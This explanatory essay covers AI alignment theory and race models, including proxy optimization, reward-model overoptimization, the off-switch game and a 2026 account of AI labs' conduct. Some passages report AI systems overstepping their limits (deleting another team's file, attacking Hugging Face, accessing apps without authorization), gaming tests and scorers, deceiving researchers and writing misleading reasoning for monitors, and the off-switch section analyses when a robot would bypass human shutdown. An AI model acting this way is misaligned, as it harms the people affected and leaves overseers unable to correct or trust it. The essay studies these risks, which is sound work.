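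Lawyers and economists call this problem incomplete contracting. Contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee every situation, drafting extra clauses costs money, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in AI for each of these reasons and call badly specified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

They also borrow a lesson about pay from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better, even though it gives up a useful incentive. Similarly, a developer might do well to reward a self-driving car less for speed, so that it doesn't sacrifice courtesy to other drivers.

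Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill in what is missing. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Language models are much better able than that robot to fill such gaps because they have read a great deal about what people expect of each other. They don't always do so, as when an agent deleted another team's file to free up space.

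*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem mathematically. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a shared limit on resources prevents them from all increasing forever. She gives a robot a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants, that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then increases the proxy as far as it can.

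Suppose the owner of a news site cares about clicks, *a*, and accuracy, *b*. The site has 100 units of effort to divide between them, so *a* + *b* ≤ 100, and neither can fall below 0. Her utility is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. She tells the robot to maximize √*a*, because clicks are easy to count.

| Clicks | Accuracy | Robot's score | Owner's utility |
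|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The owner benefits at first because the site had too few clicks. After the halfway point, she loses more from the drop in accuracy than she gains from the extra clicks, and she ends up worse off than when she started. The robot has no reason to stop earlier, because as long as any accuracy remains, it can give up a little and use the effort to get more clicks. The same argument proves the general theorem that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum.

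The size of the loss depends on how low accuracy can fall. If an editor kept accuracy from falling below 40, the robot would stop at 60 clicks and the owner's utility would be 14.07, almost the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing any attribute too far makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The attributes must also compete, because if readers clicked more on accurate stories, the robot would have a reason to keep some accuracy.

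One remedy in the model is to forbid the robot to change anything its objective omits. This prevents the loss, but in the example it leaves the robot nothing to do, because it can gain clicks only by reducing accuracy. Another remedy is to revise the objective as the world changes. The owner could ask for clicks until the site reaches 50 and then stop or ask for something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can produce steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

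### What happens when a score is optimized too far

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured how it grows as a model is optimized. Because human judgement is expensive, they used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in its place. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate the gold model's ratings, optimized a language model against a proxy, and then scored the results with the gold model.

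The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answers have moved from where they began. With reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks when *d* is about 2.7. By about 7.4 it is back to its starting value, and all the benefit of training has gone.

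Larger language models did better overall, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as big as for smaller models. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point didn't measurably improve the gold score it reached at a given distance from that point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that don't train a separate reward model. Longer answers were one cause, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

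*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is how far the language model may move. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more freedom to optimize doesn't help. More data helps only slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies log *M* by 1.5, so it improves performance by about 22% at most.

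These results support the omitted-attribute model's most useful prediction, that optimizing an imperfect proxy helps at first and later does harm. They don't confirm its mechanism, because the proxy in the experiments was an inaccurate copy of the gold model, and nothing had to compete for a fixed supply of effort. The experiments also didn't produce unlimited losses, and developers who measure the curve can stop near the peak. The gold model is itself a stand-in for people, so a bad answer that both models score highly would look like a success.

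Malenfant's game shows the same fault without any retraining. A program repeatedly rewrote the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score, and the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%. But the model went from looking for hazards 51.1% of the time to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the most attractive option was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%. Anyone who had looked only at the score would have thought the model had become more careful. The same problem appeared outside training in the agents that cheated on tests or worked together to fool a benchmark's scorer.

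### A robot with a reason to accept shutdown

People can revise a machine's objective only if the machine lets them, and Omohundro's chess robot would not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that would allow the change. It is designed to maximize a person's utility but is uncertain what her utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

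Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. If she knows which it is and never errs, the robot's options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, because she will stop the robot exactly when the action would hurt her. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result closely resembles a familiar theorem in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational person's expected outcome worse.

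Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *p*. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.4 × 20 × *p* = 6 − 14*p*.

This is still better than switching off if *p* is below 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, the robot prefers to switch itself off, since acting at once is worth −2.

A more confident robot is harder to control. If it thinks the action has a 90% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*p*, so it will bypass anyone who errs more than 18% of the time. At 99%, the threshold is about 2%. Sometimes we want a robot to bypass people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it easier to control, but it will also choose worse actions, especially when it has many to choose from.

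Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argued that the original's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes were typically unrealistic, and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, considered humans with limited rationality and again found that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about their utility. The example shows that this uncertainty isn't sufficient.

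The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is good, when the real odds are 60%, and the human errs 5% of the time. By the robot's calculation, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. At the real odds, acting is worth −2 and deferring 5.3. The robot's objective is to help the human, but its overconfidence leads it to bypass her when she needs the switch.

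The robot also defers only to learn something, a difficulty known as the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about her utility. If the robot could disable the switch and learn by other means whether the action was good, it would get the full 6, whereas deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth only 4.6. Once the robot has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer, even if it has misunderstood what people value.

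The game is more useful as advice to designers than as a prediction about trained systems. It explains why an agent should ask before doing something that might be very bad, and why overconfidence makes an agent hard to correct. But it assumes that the robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, and developers don't know how to guarantee that. They can train a language model to ask permission by rewarding it for asking, but it may learn to ask without being uncertain about human values. In that case, the game gives no reason to expect it to keep asking in new situations.

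## The arms-race model and its variants

The off-switch game has one person and one robot. Real developers also have rivals, and if a company spends an extra year making its system safe, a less careful company may release one first. Economic models of this problem treat AI development as a race in which competitors can go faster by taking more risk. Some people use the race model to argue that developers will neglect safety even if none of them wants a disaster. Others use it to argue that stopping is hopeless because somebody else will carry on. Both conclusions depend heavily on what the competitors stand to gain and lose.

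### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known version. Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

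A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would make a team prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore accept defeat if

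*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to win with as much safety as it can, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to certain defeat. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. The other team could still win by dropping its level just below 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because the leader's victory is now worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

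Both teams would gain from an agreement to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for the race's average value to a team. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3, so the average chance of a safe outcome is also 1/3. Each team wins half the time, so the race is worth 1/6 to each, compared with 1/2 if both chose complete safety.

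### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
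| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, more teams usually means a smaller gap between the best two, so the leader gives up more safety to stay ahead. The average gap is 1/3 of the capability range with two teams and 1/6 with five. Adding teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

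Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance of the gap between teams is safest. A team that doesn't know the gap can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win. A small cut in safety makes victory only slightly more likely, and it makes the AI more dangerous if the team wins. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, that added danger is enough to deter both from cutting safety at all. When the gap is public, the trailing team knows exactly how large a cut would guarantee victory, and the leader has to lower its own safety until that cut is no longer attractive.

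Information can also reduce competition. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, and more when they discover they are close. It also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues' model is an extreme case, since the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin.

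### Changing the payoffs

In that race, somebody always builds the AI, so the model can't show whether the teams would prefer to stop.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, added that outcome. She began with an ordinary arms race between two countries that each have 10 units of wealth. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a country that builds them alone takes everything the other has. She then replaced the weapons with an AI that might destroy both countries' wealth if either of them builds it. One country's average payoffs are:

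| | No risk of doom | 50% risk | Certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only its rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With no risk of doom, the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the two shops that both advertise. Each country does better by building, whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built.

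With a 50% risk, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could catch a hare alone. Each country now does best by copying the other. If the rival builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. If the rival holds back, holding back gives 0 and building gives −1. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both countries build and one where neither does, and both countries prefer the second.

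If doom is certain, winning with an unsafe system is worse than losing, so a country should refuse to build even if it knows its rival will.

If the chance of doom is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p* and building alongside a rival is worth −1 − 10*p*. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at 45%, and building stops being worthwhile altogether at 90%. Grace made these numbers up, and she points out that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a more general rule. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a 10% chance of doom, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. One commenter objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from dying of old age might value winning much more. If he thought winning was as good as doom was bad, the threshold would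 be 50%.

Developers may also race when it isn't in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) accepts that they go fast and say they are racing, but argues that going fast does not clearly serve even their selfish interests.

### How much trust a pause requires

Neither side in a stag hunt wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, but each must be confident that the other will keep it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, state the general condition. Let *q* be the probability that the rival cooperates, by developing AI responsibly or not building it at all. Cooperating is worthwhile if

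*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* > *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*,

where *a* is the payoff if both cooperate, *b* if only the rival defects, *c* if only the rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive as trust rises, as joint restraint pays more, as being betrayed costs less, and as either kind of defection pays less.

In Grace's game with a 50% risk, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 if both countries cooperate, 2 for defecting alone, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. With those numbers, a country needs to be only about 11% sure. The two games have the same structure but require very different levels of confidence in the rival's restraint, so calling the race a stag hunt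 doesn't settle whether a pause is realistic.

Katzke and Futerman make joint restraint so valuable because they think racing is worth little to either side. They start from the same premises as people who want the United States to race, namely that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If those premises are right, a country that sees its rival getting close has a reason to attack. Losing control of superintelligence would threaten the country that built it, and anyone who did control it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, partly because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. They concede that this may change if developers learn to spread training across many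 sites or train with far less computing power.

In one of their own, less encouraging examples, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. It regards a superintelligence under Chinese control as no better than one that nobody controls, so it builds. An agreement would change this decision only if it brought the chance that China builds below 10%. The United States would then need to be more than 90% sure that China would hold back, rather than 11% sure.

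Competitors may also be unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to two states that either pause to maximise safety or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe can harm them more than a safe victory would benefit them. If the harm is large enough, both states pause. If it is too small, both race, especially when they are evenly matched. Between these extremes, the game can be a stag hunt, or the leader can pause while the laggard races. The leader will probably win anyway and would rather win safely, whereas the laggard can catch up only by cutting corners. Laggards can be more cautious in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where one that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up before it uses a risky technology.

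Analysts at the RAND Corporation have also reached mixed results. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* combines the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in one model, although its title names only the first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a series of race games could create conditions for cooperation.

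### Sabotage as a deterrent

A competitor that is losing might attack the leader instead of trying to catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. It argues that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, so each will disable a rival's project before it succeeds, and that knowing this will deter them all from bidding for dominance. The theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

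Under deterrence, a large lead makes a team a target, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' race model it allows the team to be careful.

Whether the threat works depends on how vulnerable the projects are. Suppose a country would lose 10 units if its rival won the race, and 2 units from retaliation if it sabotaged that rival. If sabotage has a 60% chance of success, it prevents an average loss of 6 units and is worth attempting. If the rival protects its data centres and the chance falls to 10%, sabotage prevents an average loss of only 1 unit, so the threat is no longer believable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. It describes deterrence as promising, but predicts that it would slow AI development rather than stop it permanently.

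Katzke and Futerman count the same threat of attack among the dangers of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. The disagreement is about whether governments would see the threat clearly and early enough to be deterred.

### Races with many rounds

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers choose between safe and unsafe development in every round of a race, earning money along the way and competing for a final prize. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones, but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out all their earnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

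If the prize is large and close, only speed and setbacks matter. When everyone is unsafe, developers reach prizes *s* times as fast but keep only a fraction 1 − *p* of them. They are better off as a group if everyone is safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

For an individual developer the comparison is different. Suppose its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one, so on average it wins three times as much. Safety therefore spreads only if

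*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development takes over, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for the group, and regulation would reduce welfare.

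The last conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average the developers' payoffs and get the same thresholds when competitors share the damage from a setback. People outside the race might share the damage but not the prize, so they would probably not welcome a 30% risk.

If the prize is distant, earnings in each round matter more. Rivals also have time to respond to each other, and an unsafe developer may be caught and lose its earnings for the round. Safe development can then spread even at levels of risk that would favour unsafe development in a short race.

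In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half, but each unsafe move raised the player's risk of losing everything after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

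Players were substantially more likely to choose an unsafe move after their rival had, and the rival's previous move was the best predictor of their choice. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. It came from an unplanned analysis, and the effect of race position after two safe moves was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of that analysis. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the game to frontier language models, whose strategies were more extreme than people's.

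### The assumptions that produce the race

Armstrong and colleagues' result depends on four assumptions: there is one winner, the race ends when a team finishes, precautions only slow a team down, and nobody enforces any rules.

The assumption of a single winner is often false in business. Askell and colleagues note that companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which may outweigh the advantages of being first. If coming second is nearly as good as winning, a company has little reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes it easier for both states to pause.

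Safety can benefit a company as well as slow it down. Customers may pay more for a product they trust, and a company that harms people may have to compensate them. Drug companies also compete to be first, but Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation, liability and market pressure keep these companies from racing to the bottom on safety by making them bear much of the cost of their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

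Safety research may help rivals too. In a more complicated model, Grace imagines an opponent who spends everything on speed and has slightly worse values. An unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of each side's safety work also protects the other. A developer that invests only in safety reduces its chance of winning from 50% to zero, but this is still its best choice, because a rival's victory with a half-safe system is better than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. The result depends on the rival using the research.

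A regulator could change the payoffs. In Grace's original arms race, a fine of more than 9 units would make building unprofitable whatever the rival did. A government can impose such a fine on companies within its borders, but no one has comparable power over the United States and China. The assumption that no outsider can change the payoffs is therefore much more realistic for states than for companies.

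*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the pressure to race into parts that come from the contest, from discounting future gains, and from harm to others that a developer doesn't count. An impatient developer with no rivals would therefore still have a reason to go too fast.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race with no finish line. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

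Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5% a year and they face no risk. Keeping pace is more profitable for both if racing carries a constant disaster rate of more than 5% a year. But for both to keep pace, neither firm can have a reason to race ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the risk is low enough and keep pace if it is high enough, while at intermediate levels either outcome is an equilibrium. The firms in this model care only about lost profits, so restraint would be easier if they also cared about harm to the public.

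In the model, firms can't speed up safety research by investing in it, although real developers can. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also fixes the rate of safety progress, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team chooses its safety level only once, so it can use what it knows about its rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, so they can also respond when a rival breaks away, which makes breaking away less attractive. If a firm can hide its most capable systems until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and restraint becomes harder to sustain.

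## How AI companies and governments behaved compared with the race models

In 2026 senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, and OpenAI briefly stopped part of its training, but both companies kept releasing new models. Armstrong and colleagues' race model assumes that the contest ends when one team wins, that precautions only slow a team down, and that nobody enforces any rules. These assumptions can be checked against the companies' record.

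### A lead that changes hands

On October 28, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of model ability. Three weeks later, it ranked Google's newest release third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. OpenAI predicted in a cybersecurity plan that the most advanced hacking abilities would soon extend beyond the leading American developers, because techniques spread and competitors adapt.

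In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a narrow lead over a hostile rival would give up most of its precautions. Real developers in close races have still delayed models to make them safer, most likely because they lose little by briefly falling behind. They keep most of their customers and may lead again within months.

A single winner could still emerge if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the company concentrates on this kind of self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and each doubles its research speed on reaching a certain level of capability. In the three months before its rival reaches that level, the leader does work that would have taken six months at the old speed, so its lead in capability doubles. But the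 follower then doubles its speed too, so it is still only three months behind. To win permanently, the leader would have to use those three months to do something its rival couldn't undo.

### What safety costs a developer

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests then suggested that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, and a significant number of research workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, or about a sixth of the combined total.

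The race model allows for losses like these from carelessness, but only once the winner builds its AI. OpenAI's agents attacked a company long before any developer had won the race, and the clean-up brought what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Han and colleagues' version, in which unsafe developers can lose their earnings during the race, is closer to what happened.

Safety work can also improve the product. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The model also reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1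 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The decision doesn't show that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit. The wait for a successor was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions is hard to sell as well as dangerous. Pachocki makes a similar point about research. Training on human ratings began as a way to make models behave as people wanted, and it was also key to the first AI assistants that people found useful.

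There is also plenty of evidence of haste. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "critical" rating, which the company had never given a model before. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, followed the same month, a pace that Gangwar calls "breakneck speed". Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. Until the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI hadn't monitored every training run in which models could use tools.

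Some employees thought the companies' haste mattered more than their pauses. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he believed that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they might never control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

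### Promises that depend on rivals

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, real developers can publish safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of danger. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of another change that made testing for disinformation voluntary.

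Anthropic also took its rivals into account when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to pause training if it couldn't meet its own safety standards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Conditional promises can discourage carelessness, because a company gains less from cutting corners if it knows that more careful competitors will relax their own rules to keep up. But the least careful developer may then set the standard for everyone. If one company releases a dangerous model, a second can cite it when relaxing its rules, and a third can cite both.

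OpenAI's rules became stricter again after the attack on Hugging Face. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, like those engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants, as a goal.

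In November Pachocki went further and proposed limits that no developer would cross until its safeguards had improved. He suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a pretrained model is about the next word fragment. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems.

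Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that each company tests its models on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. He also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, score almost the same on the pretraining measure but 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. The limit would have the same fault as the news site's objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because developers could comply with it and put their effort into whatever it left out.

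Kaplan's post raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. That would address the lack of trust, which is the main obstacle to a pause if the race is a stag hunt. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had warned in October that OpenAI would find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Models that never leave the company

Neither the simple race nor Grace's game, in which a country either builds or doesn't, allows for a company that builds a model without releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The article also reports that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain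 in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Some staff think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

A company that keeps a model for internal use gives up some sales and keeps the model away from criminals, which looks like restraint. But it can also use the model to develop the next one, and may then advance faster than a rival that spends its computing power on serving customers.

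Much of the danger also remains when a company uses a model only internally. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the disaster happens when the winner builds its AI, whether or not it sells access. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI told her that its new safety requirements could slow releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the research stage and internal use as well as public release.

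Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. If a company releases nothing for six months, outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped or is using a hidden model to get ahead. That uncertainty could be enough to prevent a pause in Grace's stag hunt, and it also makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A rule that covered only releases could therefore make the race harder to see without slowing it.

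### Governments that want to win

The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, that is the highest level of enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, at which a rival's safe victory is no better than a disaster.

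The government's actions are less single-minded. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes how, in June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to let officials approve access customer by customer. The administration wouldn't have asked for a delay if it thought any delay was fatal.

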